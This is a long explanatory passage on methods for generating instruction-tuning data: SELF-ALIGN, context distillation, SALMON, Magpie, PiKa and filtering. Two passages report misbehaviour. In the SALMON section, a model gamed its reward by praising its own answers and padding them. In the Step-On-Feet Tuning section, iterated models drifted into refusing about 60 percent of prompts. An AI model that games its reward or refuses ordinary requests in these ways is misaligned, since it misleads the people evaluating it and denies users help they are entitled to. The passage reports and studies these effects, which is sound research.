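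Yes, and Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, describe this as the usual approach: most current pipelines start from documents and have a teacher model write both the question and the answer. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on existing datasets. It answered 50.4 percent of history questions correctly when trained on the Web Reconstruction data, and 52.8 percent when trained on a much larger collection of real conversations with chatbots.

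### Questions from one person, answers from another

In *FineInstructions* (January 2026), Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch went back to using human wording. They collected questions and requests that people had typed into search engines, forums and chatbots, and had a small model replace the specific details with labeled blanks. This produced about 18 million templates, such as "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?"

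For each document, a search model finds six templates that the document might answer. Another small model fills in the blanks and chooses excerpts for the response. It may add a few words or rephrase slightly, but at least 80 percent of the response must come from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a program copies the text in between. A judge model then rates the pairs from 1 to 5, and only pairs rated 4 or higher are kept. The published dataset has more than a billion pairs.

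Copying text from a document prevents most invention, but it also preserves the document's faults. For example, one document is a message about flossing from an argument on a mailing list for people with diabetes. The pipeline matched it with the template above and produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer lists gum disease, dry mouth, cavities and lost teeth, and it keeps a misspelling from the message. A person wrote nearly every word, but the answer covers only oral health, so it would not satisfy someone who wanted to know the effects of diabetes in general.

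Patel and colleagues had enough pairs to pretrain models on them instead of on ordinary documents. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs scored 33.0 percent on MixEval, a mix of questions from academic tests, compared with 24.0 percent for a model trained on the documents the pairs came from. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Some of the gap probably comes from practice with the question format, because the model trained on documents wasn't fine-tuned on instructions before the test. But a model trained on another set of generated questions and answers scored only 27.1 percent, so the format alone doesn't explain the result. The variety of real users' requests is a plausible reason for the rest. The other set also attached its questions to the documents, so its model had less practice with questions that stand alone.

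The filter mattered much less here than it did for Humpback. Without it, the MixEval score was practically the same, at 33.3. On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the model trained on filtered pairs 61.4 percent of the time, but in a smaller run with 23 billion tokens it preferred the unfiltered version slightly more often. One likely reason is that the pipeline matches questions to documents and extracts the useful excerpts before filtering, while Humpback's filter was applied to whole passages.

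All these methods need suitable documents. In specialist fields, collections of them are often proprietary, expensive or unavailable, as Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) observe in *DS²-INSTRUCT*. But for many languages, ordinary text is much easier to find than instruction data. Köksal and other researchers have combined the LongForm approach with machine translation to produce instruction data in 200 languages.

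## Can written principles take the place of example answers?

Instruction backtranslation depends on good answers that people have already written. SELF-ALIGN needs very few, because people write general rules for answering and a base model writes the answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (May 2023). They applied it to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and called the resulting assistant Dromedary. By their count, people supplied fewer than 300 lines of text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples.

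### From principles to training data

The first stage produces instructions, mostly through Self-Instruct with its 175 seeds and LLaMA as the generator. Sun and colleagues also wrote 20 adversarial seeds, for types of question that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events, today's weather or the law. LLaMA lists topics for each type and then writes new instructions about them. This stage gave 267,597 ordinary instructions and 99,121 adversarial ones.

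In the second stage, LLaMA answers each instruction with the principles and worked examples in its prompt. The principles include discouraging illegal or harmful activity, admitting a lack of knowledge, and reciting relevant passages when a question concerns something in Wikipedia. Before each answer, the model writes "internal thoughts", a few sentences that describe the question and list the principles that apply. Filtering kept 258,878 of the instruction-answer pairs, about 71 percent.

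The third stage, principle engraving, fine-tunes the original LLaMA on the instructions and answers alone. The resulting model often answered too briefly or recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. Its training answers were short partly because the principles and examples took up about 1,800 tokens, leaving only 256 for the thoughts and answer.

The fourth stage, verbose cloning, addresses this. The engraved model answers the instructions again, with a prompt that describes an "extensive" version of Dromedary, and the original LLaMA trains on the 358,777 longer answers. Here is an invented instruction at each stage:

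| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model writes or learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | Topics and question types, including "Olympic medals" and "knowledge of future events" | "Predict which country will win the most medals at the 2032 Olympics." |
| 2. Answer | 16 principles, five examples and the instruction | Thoughts: my knowledge ends in 2021, so rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. Answer: "I can't predict the 2032 results, but the United States won the most medals in Tokyo." |
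| 3. Training | A short introduction to Dromedary and the instruction | The answer, without the thoughts |
| 4. Longer answer | A description of the "extensive" Dromedary and the instruction | Several paragraphs on past results and why predictions are uncertain |
| 4. Training | A short introduction to Dromedary and the instruction | The longer answer |

The student's training prompt replaces the 16 principles with a line stating that Dromedary tries to be helpful, ethical and reliable.

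Anthropic's earlier *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) also used written principles, but it started with an assistant trained with human feedback to be helpful. The assistant answered harmful requests, criticized each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. SELF-ALIGN starts from a base model and applies its principles before the model answers, but all of them have to fit in one prompt.

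### Why the principles can be removed

LLaMA could already follow the principles when they were in its prompt, so it may seem odd that training on its own answers taught it anything. It learned because it wrote the answers with the principles in view and then had to reproduce them without. Let C be the principles and examples, x an instruction and y an answer. Training reduces the forward KL divergence

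KL(p₀(y | x, C) ‖ p(y | x))

where p₀ is the original LLaMA and p is the student. Suppose LLaMA admits 90 percent of the time that it can't predict the 2032 medals when C is in the prompt, but only 5 percent of the time otherwise, and makes a prediction in all other cases. The divergence is then

0.9 log(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.95) = 2.38

Training can lower the divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities only by changing the weights so that the student admits ignorance more often without the principles. If the principles stayed in the training prompt, the student would start with the same probabilities as the teacher, and the divergence would already be zero.

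Removing the thoughts works similarly. If t stands for the thoughts, the answers that remain follow

p₀(y | x, C) = Σₜ p₀(t | x, C) p₀(y | x, C, t)

which averages over all the thoughts the model might have written. The student learns to give the answer without first writing out which rules apply. (Filtering and less random sampling make both equations approximate for SELF-ALIGN.)

This technique is context distillation, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their context was 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on the context itself would have a different effect, which they illustrate with a list of numbers. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common but doesn't predict that its next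 text will begin with 64. Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the list were already in its prompt.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, showed that the technique also works for task instructions, training examples and written-out reasoning. When they used it to teach a model to write database queries from examples, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on those examples by 9 percent.

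A distilled model can be slightly worse than the prompted model it copies. In Askell and colleagues' test, people preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time. But Sun and colleagues report that their engraved model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA with the full prompt. Their filter may have helped, since the engraved model trained only on answers that passed it.

In later versions, such as *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the answers instead, without the context, and the teacher scores them with it, as in on-policy distillation. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that a model trained this way can get worse when the original context is added back to its prompt. This could affect a developer who trains a set of principles into a model and later adds them to the prompt for safety.

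### Dromedary's results

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false claims from models, and on about 200 pairs of answers from which the model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The first two columns of the table show percentages for TruthfulQA answers the model wrote itself, and the rest show percentages for the pairs.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All pairs |
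|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 57 | 53 | 71 | 83 | 72 | 77 |
| Alpaca 65B (retrained) | 47 | 47 | 76 | 85 | 72 | 79 |
| Dromedary before verbose cloning | 74 | 57 | 91 | 86 | 74 | 85 |
| Dromedary, final | 72 | 61 | 91 | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| Vicuna 13B | 84 | 84 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT | not tested | not tested | 95 | 85 | 80 | 87 |

The clearest gain is the 20 points in harmlessness. Each category has about 50 pairs, so that gain is about ten pairs, while the changes in helpfulness and honesty are one or two.

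Principle engraving raised the share of truthful answers by 17 points, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only 4 points. Many of the additional truthful answers evidently avoided false claims by giving little information.

Dromedary also scored 69 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which Sun and colleagues describe as better than GPT-4's score. But they had Dromedary judge each option separately as true or false, and they took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report, so the comparison isn't reliable.

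On Vicuna's 80 questions, GPT-4 rated Dromedary above Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna, although Vicuna is a fifth of Dromedary's size. Dromedary's prompt for this test included two sample conversations. It was relatively good at estimation, mathematics and programming, and weaker at writing, role-play and general knowledge. Its programming could still be careless. It wrote a program that counted the word "specific" when asked for a C++ program to count how often a specific word occurs in a file.

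Verbose cloning made the answers more informative and improved their quality on Vicuna's questions. But the overall score on the pairs fell from 85 to 83 percent, and scores on several multiple-choice tests also fell. Sun and colleagues call these declines a "verbose tax" and don't know what causes them. The drop on the pairs is only about four questions, so it could be due to chance.

### Does the model follow the principles or the examples?

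The questions in the five examples are about who will be president in 2025, who Zhiqing Sun is (the paper's first author), how to sort a list, what the weather is, and what family alpacas belong to. None of them is a harmful request, yet when asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary declined and warned that this is illegal, while Alpaca listed several methods. Dromedary's refusal probably came partly from the principles and partly from what LLaMA had already learned about how an ethical assistant would respond.

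However, the wording came from the examples. Dromedary began, "As an AI language model, I am unable to", then offered "the following information" in a numbered list, which is almost the same form as the example about the president.

Dromedary could also fail on questions answered in its examples. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is, the final model made up a birth year and a professorship in Santa Cruz, though the example answer said that it didn't know. When asked about today's weather in New York, it gave the city's population and area. Both answers began "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the alpaca example, so the model seems to have copied the form of that example instead of following the two that covered these questions.

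A later reproduction gives stronger evidence that the examples matter. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, used the 16 principles and five examples with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers repeated the process three times, with each new model writing the next set of answers. By the end, 60.4 percent of the answers were refusals such as "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to". Two of the five examples had this form, by the researchers' count.

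They then kept the principles but drew four examples at random from a varied pool of 48, of which only five were refusals. The refusal rate fell to 23.4 percent. After a single round of training, the model with the new examples beat the one with the old examples on 45 of Vicuna's 80 questions and lost on 32. But ChatGPT had written about half of the new examples, so better writing may have contributed to these results along with variety.

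Written rules seem to have more effect on larger models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a test in which base models received no further training, only a prompt containing a general description of a good assistant and a few examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 1.50 out of 5 for safety without the description or examples. With the description and one example, about renewable energy, it scored 4.88, so it didn't need an example of a refusal. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 4.29 with three examples, including one about a request to torture someone, and 4.97 with eight.

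*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested such prompts on more base models and found that most did worse than their fine-tuned versions. The gap was larger on follow-up questions, possibly because the prompt contained no example of one.

The number of principles may matter less than one would expect. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles didn't noticeably improve harmlessness, although it made the rewritten answers more varied. The most direct test would be to remove principles one at a time, but Sun and colleagues left that to future work, so it is unclear how many of Dromedary's 16 principles were necessary.

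### Was this alignment "from scratch"?

Sun and colleagues use the phrase to mean that Dromedary, unlike Alpaca and Vicuna, didn't rely on an assistant that others had already trained. This is essentially true of the answers, and the only exception they mention is 910 short training pairs adapted from the Vicuna project to teach Dromedary its name and origin. But the people who wrote the rules knew what a finished assistant looked like, and they took ideas from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Three of their five examples contain the phrase "As an AI language model", which also appears in the answers of Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's output.

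A base model might also have picked up an assistant's habits from chatbot conversations on the web. This is unlikely to explain much in Dromedary's case, because LLaMA's training data dates from before ChatGPT's release. However, a base model doesn't need such conversations to act somewhat like an assistant. *base llms refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Pythia, whose training data is older still, refused 13 percent of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Many of the refusals were incompetent, so the second figure is evidence of a tendency to refuse more than an ability to do it well.

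Exposure to chatbot conversations also doesn't necessarily change a base model much. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared Pythia's self-reports with those of OLMo 2, whose training data includes such conversations. The two base models did not differ, though the researchers had expected them to.

Developers now deliberately add assistant data to pretraining, which makes the claim harder to test. The South Korean company SK Telecom included examples formatted as instruction data in the later part of pretraining its A.X K2 model, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *It's All Training* (2026) goes further and builds instruction following into an entirely generated pretraining corpus, so no separate fine-tuning stage is needed. If SELF-ALIGN worked on a base model like these, its success would be partly due to the instruction data already used in pretraining.

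### From answers to rewards

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to reinforcement learning in *SALMON*, five months after Dromedary. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and an improved version of SELF-ALIGN, with six examples written in a fuller style. They no longer needed verbose cloning, which again suggests that the examples largely determine the form of the answers, though the new base model's ability to handle longer texts may also have helped.

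The researchers next trained a reward model that scores answers according to whatever principles are in its prompt. The fine-tuned assistant wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 questions and compared them under one principle at a time. For each training example, the researchers then picked several principles at random and turned some into their opposites. The principle with the clearest preference determined which answer was labeled better. For example, if answer A is slightly more concise but answer B is much more honest, the label favors B, or A if the honesty principle has been reversed. Because the same pair of answers can have either label, the reward model has to use the principles to predict the label.

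Written principles made it possible to correct an assistant's bad habits without new human ratings. During reinforcement learning, the assistant began to praise its own answers, give vague advice instead of solutions, and add unnecessary lessons, all of which earned high rewards. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle against each habit and report that this worked well.

The final model, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations with GPT-4 as the judge. Meta's assistant, Llama 2 Chat, scored 6.88, although Meta used about 27,500 human demonstrations and 1.4 million human preferences. Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so training on answers written under the principles was enough to match Llama 2 Chat on this test. The further gain from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the reward included a bonus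 for length, and GPT-4 may have scored longer answers higher.

People wrote very little new material for Dromedary-2, but the project reused a large amount of earlier human work. Sun and colleagues list its human supervision as six demonstrations and no preferences, which leaves out that earlier work. They first trained the reward model on existing preference data, including 160,000 human judgments that Anthropic had published. The instructions were also no longer all generated, since 90,000 came from ShareGPT and others came from Dolly and OpenAssistant.

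Some newer projects have models write the principles too. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) has a model find principles that help it correct its own answers, then groups them into a shorter list that people can check. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model writes a guideline against a new type of attack, revises it after its own mistakes, and then trains on the resulting behavior. *Reflect* (2026) keeps a human-written list but applies it while the model answers users. This lets people change the principles without retraining the model first, but each answer takes more computation. The corrected answers can later serve as training data.

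## How much depends on the seeds and the filters?

All the methods so far start from something people wrote and discard part of what the model generates, but the amounts vary widely. Three later projects varied the seeds or the filtering. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) discarded more than four fifths of Alpaca's data. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), from the group that compared 20 teachers, used no seeds. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the seeds with short descriptions of people.

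| Method | Seed | Generator | Main filter | Generated | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | GPT-3 | Word overlap, keywords, length | — | 52,445 instructions |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 examples | text-davinci-002 | Duplicates, incomplete examples | — | 68,478 |
| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions | ChatGPT | Four rejection tests | 208,000 rewrites | about 198,000 |
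| Humpback | 3,200 pairs | LLaMA | The model's own rating | 502,000 | 41,821 |
| SELF-ALIGN | 195 prompts, 16 principles, 5 examples | LLaMA | Rules | 366,718 | 258,878 |
| AlpaGasus | Alpaca's 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT's rating | 52,002 | 9,229 |
| Magpie-Pro | None | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Model ratings, reward model, length | 1 million | 300,000 |
| PiKa | Descriptions of people | GPT-4o | Quality check, reward model | — | 30,000 |
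| DS²-INSTRUCT | A task description | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Agreement between answers | — | 6,000 per task |

The table can't show which design is best, because the student models and the tests differ too. Finding the best design takes experiments that change one part and hold the others fixed.

### What can a filter catch?

Seeds show the generator what form a task takes, and their subjects influence what it writes about. Filters can only remove examples, and each kind of filter misses different problems.

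| Filter | What it can remove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Near copies of earlier instructions | Rewordings and wrong answers |
| Keyword and length rules | Requests for images, stock refusals, empty answers | Any error in ordinary words |
| A model's rating | Off-topic or incomplete answers, errors the model recognizes | Well-written errors it doesn't recognize |
| A reward model | Repetition, refusals, answers people would dislike | False answers people would like |
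| Agreement between repeated answers | Ambiguous questions, unstable answers | A mistake the model makes every time |

Self-Instruct's overlap filter can't catch wrong answers because it compares only the instructions. Suppose the pool contains "Name the largest desert in Asia", and the generator produces "Name the longest river in Africa" with the answer "The Congo". The right answer is the Nile, but the example passes because the two instructions have a ROUGE-L score of 0.5, below the limit of 0.7. Keyword rules would pass it too. A model used to rate examples would probably give it a low rating if it knew African geography.

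Magpie uses a reward model to compare each generated response with one that the base model writes to the same instruction, with a few examples in its prompt. If the generated response scores −2 and the base model's scores −5, the difference is 3, and the example stays. If the difference is negative, the base model can already do better and would learn little from the example.

### Can the seeds be left out?

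Magpie depends on the chat template, the fixed layout in which an assistant receives its input. In Llama 3's template, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Normally a program inserts the user's message between the first two. Magpie works as follows:

1. The program gives the assistant only the marker that opens the user's turn. The assistant continues the text, as any language model does, and what usually follows this marker is a request. So it writes one, such as "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?", and then the closing marker.
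2. The program puts this request into the full template, and the same model answers it in the ordinary way.

Repeating the first step with some randomness in word choice gives a different request each time. Xu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant to produce 3 million examples at an estimated 12 cents per thousand, and the 70-billion-parameter version to produce 1 million at $1.10 per thousand.

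Developers usually compute the loss only on responses, so the assistant is not directly trained to write requests. Xu and colleagues found that the method works even then, which is a little surprising. They suspect that the model retains an implicit memory of the instructions it saw, but they left the question open.

Magpie's human input comes from the generator's training rather than from seed tasks. Meta trained the Llama 3 assistants on more than 10 million examples, so they had already learned what GPT-3 had to be shown through Self-Instruct's 175 tasks. Magpie therefore needs an assistant as its generator, while Self-Instruct can start from a base model.

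Xu and colleagues compared Magpie with Self-Instruct by generating 100,000 examples with each, using the same 8-billion-parameter assistant, and training the Llama 3 base model on each set. The Magpie student had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, and the Self-Instruct student 7.2 percent. They attribute the gap to the seeds, because most of the Self-Instruct instructions followed the seeds' patterns. But the responses also differed, because Self-Instruct's prompts were designed for a base model and tend to produce brief answers, whereas Magpie lets the assistant answer as it normally would. The Self-Instruct student's win rate was only 5.2 percent before the correction for length, which suggests that its answers were short. The test shows that human seeds are unnecessary with such a generator, but the seeds may not have caused the whole gap.

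Without seeds, the topics depend on what the generator tends to produce. More than half of Magpie-Pro's instructions are requests for information, and few require reasoning. The student model trained on them scored 47.9 percent on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 71.7 percent for Meta's own assistant. Xu and colleagues then generated 150,000 more examples on mathematics, programming and reasoning. To steer the topics, they put a few sentences describing a specialist chatbot before the user's turn, which partly replaced seeds. With these examples added, the score rose to 63.1 percent.

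### Personas and keywords

PiKa steers its generator, GPT-4o, with personas. These are descriptions of people in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, taken from a public collection derived from web text. For each persona, GPT-4o wrote a demanding request to suit that person and then several answers, and a reward model picked the best answer. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the instructions at an average of 7.39 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 2.65 for Magpie-Pro's.

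A Llama 3 model trained on PiKa's 30,000 examples had a length-corrected win rate of 32.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.1 percent for one trained on 300,000 Magpie-Pro examples and 28.4 percent for Meta's own assistant. But PiKa's teacher, GPT-4o, is stronger than the Llama model that generated Magpie-Pro, and it was also the main judge. PiKa still came first when GPT-5 was the judge, though GPT-5 is also an OpenAI model. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, PiKa's average (63.5) was almost the same as Magpie-Pro's (63.2) and below that of Meta's assistant (67.4).

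A test within PiKa is more informative, because it compares sets of 10,000 examples from the same project:

| Instructions | Difficulty | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 3.11 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Personas, easy | 2.91 | 15.0% | 21.9% |
| Personas, medium | 3.64 | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Personas, expert | 7.39 | 30.3% | 31.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains come from difficulty, but that difficulty isn't enough without personas. The table supports only the first claim. The set without personas was easy, so the table has no results for difficult instructions without them. At about the same low difficulty, personas raised the length-corrected score by eight points but left the plain win rate unchanged.

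DS²-INSTRUCT, by Xu and colleagues at Northwestern University (a different Xu again), builds its own list of topics for a specialist task. A model lists 50 keywords based on a description of the task. Over 100 rounds, it then adds ideas a learner would need beforehand and more advanced ones. For each keyword, it writes questions at six levels, from recalling a fact to creating something new. It answers each question several times, and the program keeps the question only if enough of the final answers agree.

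The researchers made 6,000 examples for each of seven tests in fields such as finance, medicine and mathematics. They report that students trained on this data did substantially better than students trained on the output of earlier methods, including a version of Self-Instruct with human-written seed questions for each field, the same generator and the same number of examples. This is good evidence that expert-written seeds aren't essential, although the comparison also changed the question types and the filter. The method still takes some of its keywords from human-written sources such as published papers, court opinions and Wikipedia.

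### Does a careful filter beat a crude one?

For AlpaGasus, ChatGPT rated the accuracy of every Alpaca example from 0 to 5, and Chen and colleagues kept those rated 4.5 or higher. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA models trained on these 9,229 examples beat models trained on all 52,002 across four sets of requests. They also beat models trained on 9,000 examples drawn at random, so the selection helped, not just the smaller size. When three people compared answers to 160 of the requests, AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64 by majority vote.

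Filtering helped less on the benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the scores for reasoning, reading and programming by less than one point each. The score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, fell from 40.9 to 38.8. Discarding so many examples may have reduced the model's training on less common subjects.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) filtered the Alpaca data without a model, by keeping the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on these examples with the same model trained on LIMA, a small set that people had chosen and written with care. The model trained on the long examples won 46.3 percent of comparisons and lost 28.3 percent. It also beat models trained on the full Alpaca data and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. ChatGPT had rated most of the longest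 examples only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have removed them.

Model judges tend to favor long answers, and this student's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,810 characters, three times as long as those of the student trained on all of Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to rule out length as the explanation:

- They stopped the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The rivals still lost, but a model that has to keep going after it has finished will often add padding.
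- They used prompts to make two Mistral models write answers of similar length (184 tokens on average for the student trained on long examples and 197 for the one trained on all of Alpaca). The judges still preferred the former, which is stronger evidence because the rival could plan a longer answer.
- They had people compare it with the full-Alpaca student and told them to ignore length. It won 71 percent of 425 votes. People may not be able to ignore length completely, and the study didn't include LIMA or AlpaGasus.

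Zhao and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, and it does show that length bias doesn't fully explain the win over the full Alpaca data. The win over LIMA is less certain, because the model trained on LIMA wrote answers a quarter shorter than the winner's on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 2.74 percent against 3.16, a difference of about three prompts. LIMA did better when the model being trained was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

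Selecting by length probably works because most of Alpaca's answers are very short. A student trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples won 72 percent of comparisons against one trained on 1,000 random examples, and lost 10 percent. With Evol-Instruct, whose answers are already fuller, the figures were 40 and 31 percent. Having ChatGPT rewrite the 1,000 long Alpaca answers helped more than selecting them had. It raised the student's AlpacaEval 2 score from 3.16 to 6.00 percent while making its answers slightly shorter.

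### Can useful examples look ordinary?

A rating measures how good a response looks, which may not be how much a student learns from it. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, took about 250,000 real user requests and created three sets of responses. In one, the teacher answered normally. In another, it wrote five answers and a model picked the best. The third used contrastive decoding, which scores each possible next token by

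score = log p(token | assistant) − log p(token | base model)

where the base model is the one from which the developer made the teacher. Subtracting its prediction removes what both models have in common and leaves what assistant training added. Suppose the assistant gives "The" a probability of 0.5 and "Fill" 0.4, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The scores are 0 and 2.1, so the response begins with "Fill". A freak token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 would score 4.6, so the method considers only tokens that the assistant finds reasonably likely.

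These are the averages over nine pairs of teacher and student:

| Responses | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45.3 | 42.1% | 73.7 |
| Best of five | 46.6 | 43.1% | 73.3 |
| Contrastive | 48.9 | 45.5% | 74.5 |

Filtering by picking the best of five answers gained about one point on two tests and nothing on the third. Contrastive decoding gained more, but a model judge rated its responses about the same in quality as the normal ones, so a filter based on those ratings could not have found the difference. Ichinose and colleagues argue that the teacher's pretrained knowledge acts as noise in training data. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since contrastive decoding also changes the style of the responses.

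In *OPTIMSYN*, Fan and colleagues instead estimate each example's effect on the student. They use a small validation set of questions like those the student should learn to answer, and compute

influence = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ, uᵢ)

The sum runs over the passes through the training data, and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in pass i. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on a validation question, and uᵢ is the corresponding direction for the new example, adjusted for the training algorithm. A training step on the example should improve the answer to the validation question if the two vectors point the same way, and have almost no effect if they are at right angles.

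The score then guides generation. One model reads a document and writes several sets of instructions for making a question from it, and a larger model writes a question and answer for each set. The first model's reward is the influence score, with a penalty for invalid examples, so reinforcement learning trains it to write instructions that produce examples helpful to the student. Fan and colleagues found that generated examples could resemble the validation questions in meaning but differ greatly in influence, which is a problem for filters based on similarity.

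A student trained this way had the best score, or tied for it, on five of twelve tests against students trained on existing datasets. On history questions from MMLU-Pro, it scored 57.0 percent, compared with 52.8 for the next-best student. But the validation questions also came from MMLU-Pro. In medicine, the validation questions were the test questions of MedQA, one of the twelve tests, so the result there (58.8 percent, a tie) isn't a fair measure. The existing datasets also came from other generators, so it is hard to credit the gains to the influence score alone.

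### Which parts matter in controlled comparisons?

Xu and colleagues tested several parts of Magpie separately, always with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model as the student. Magpie-Air is the data from the smaller generator.

| Change | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air: filtered instead of raw data | 22.0% → 22.7% | 15.8% → 14.9% |
| Magpie-Pro: filtered instead of raw data | 21.7% → 25.1% | 15.9% → 18.9% |
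| Magpie-Pro: 1 million raw examples instead of 300,000 | 21.7% → 24.2% | 15.9% → 16.7% |
| Magpie-Pro: choice among six filters | 23.2% to 25.2% | 17.9% to 18.9% |
| Magpie-Air: Qwen2-7B writes the responses | 22.7% → 15.0% | 14.9% → 13.7% |

Each AlpacaEval score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so most of these differences could be partly due to chance. The six filters used different thresholds for quality, difficulty and reward, but the choice made little difference. Five of them also selected the longest responses. The sixth, which did not, scored 24.9 percent, almost the same as the best.

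Changing the model that wrote the responses had the largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where the student lost a third of its score. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the drop slight and conclude that Magpie depends little on the response writer. They consider the replacement, Qwen2-7B, about as good as the Llama assistant or slightly weaker, so the loss may come partly from Qwen's poorer fit with a Llama student. The response writer also mattered in Self-Instruct, whose student improved when a stronger model rewrote the responses.

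How much a filter matters depends on the data going into it. Humpback's raw web passages were useless without one, and filtering Alpaca's uneven data by ChatGPT's ratings improved it, whereas Magpie's answers came from a capable assistant and needed little cleaning. Human-written seeds matter most when the generator is a base model. When the generator is an assistant, a description of a person or a task can replace them, but PiKa's results suggest that the difficulty of the instructions still matters a lot.

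## What happens when a model is trained on its own output repeatedly?

Humpback's improved model rated the web pairs a second time, and the second selection was better than the first. In principle, a model could repeatedly write data, train on it and write better data, but it isn't obvious how a model could learn anything from text it wrote itself.

Without a filter, it mostly can't. If the training data are random samples of the model's own responses, the student already matches the teacher, and any change comes from chance in the sample. Improvement needs a source of new information:

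- Seeds and outside text can contain facts and kinds of request that the model would rarely produce.
- Checks such as running code give a result that doesn't depend on the model's opinion.
- A model may recognize a good answer more reliably than it produces one. It is easier to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 than to find the factors of 391.

A filter can turn a check, or the model's own ability to recognize good answers, into better training data. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a filter keeps 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter keeps 540 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so about 82 percent of the remaining data is right. A filter no better than chance keeps the same share of both. If that share is half, 300 right answers and 200 wrong ones remain, which is still 60 percent. In general,

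odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

where the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. In the example they rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

If the student became as accurate as its training data and the filter worked equally well again, a second round would produce data that is 93 percent right. Either assumption could fail. The remaining wrong answers are ones the filter missed, and training on them makes the student more likely to repeat them. The filter may also keep mostly answers to easy questions, which teach the student little.

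### Model collapse

Repeated training on its own output can also make a model worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, gradually lose information about the original data.

Rare content disappears first. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 random responses from the previous model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If that happens, a model that matches its data exactly will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model. Common content lasts longer, but its share also drifts by chance, and if the process continued indefinitely, all responses would become identical.

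In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model write continuations for every passage in the dataset, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some errors it would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one model listed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires alongside the one in Rome.

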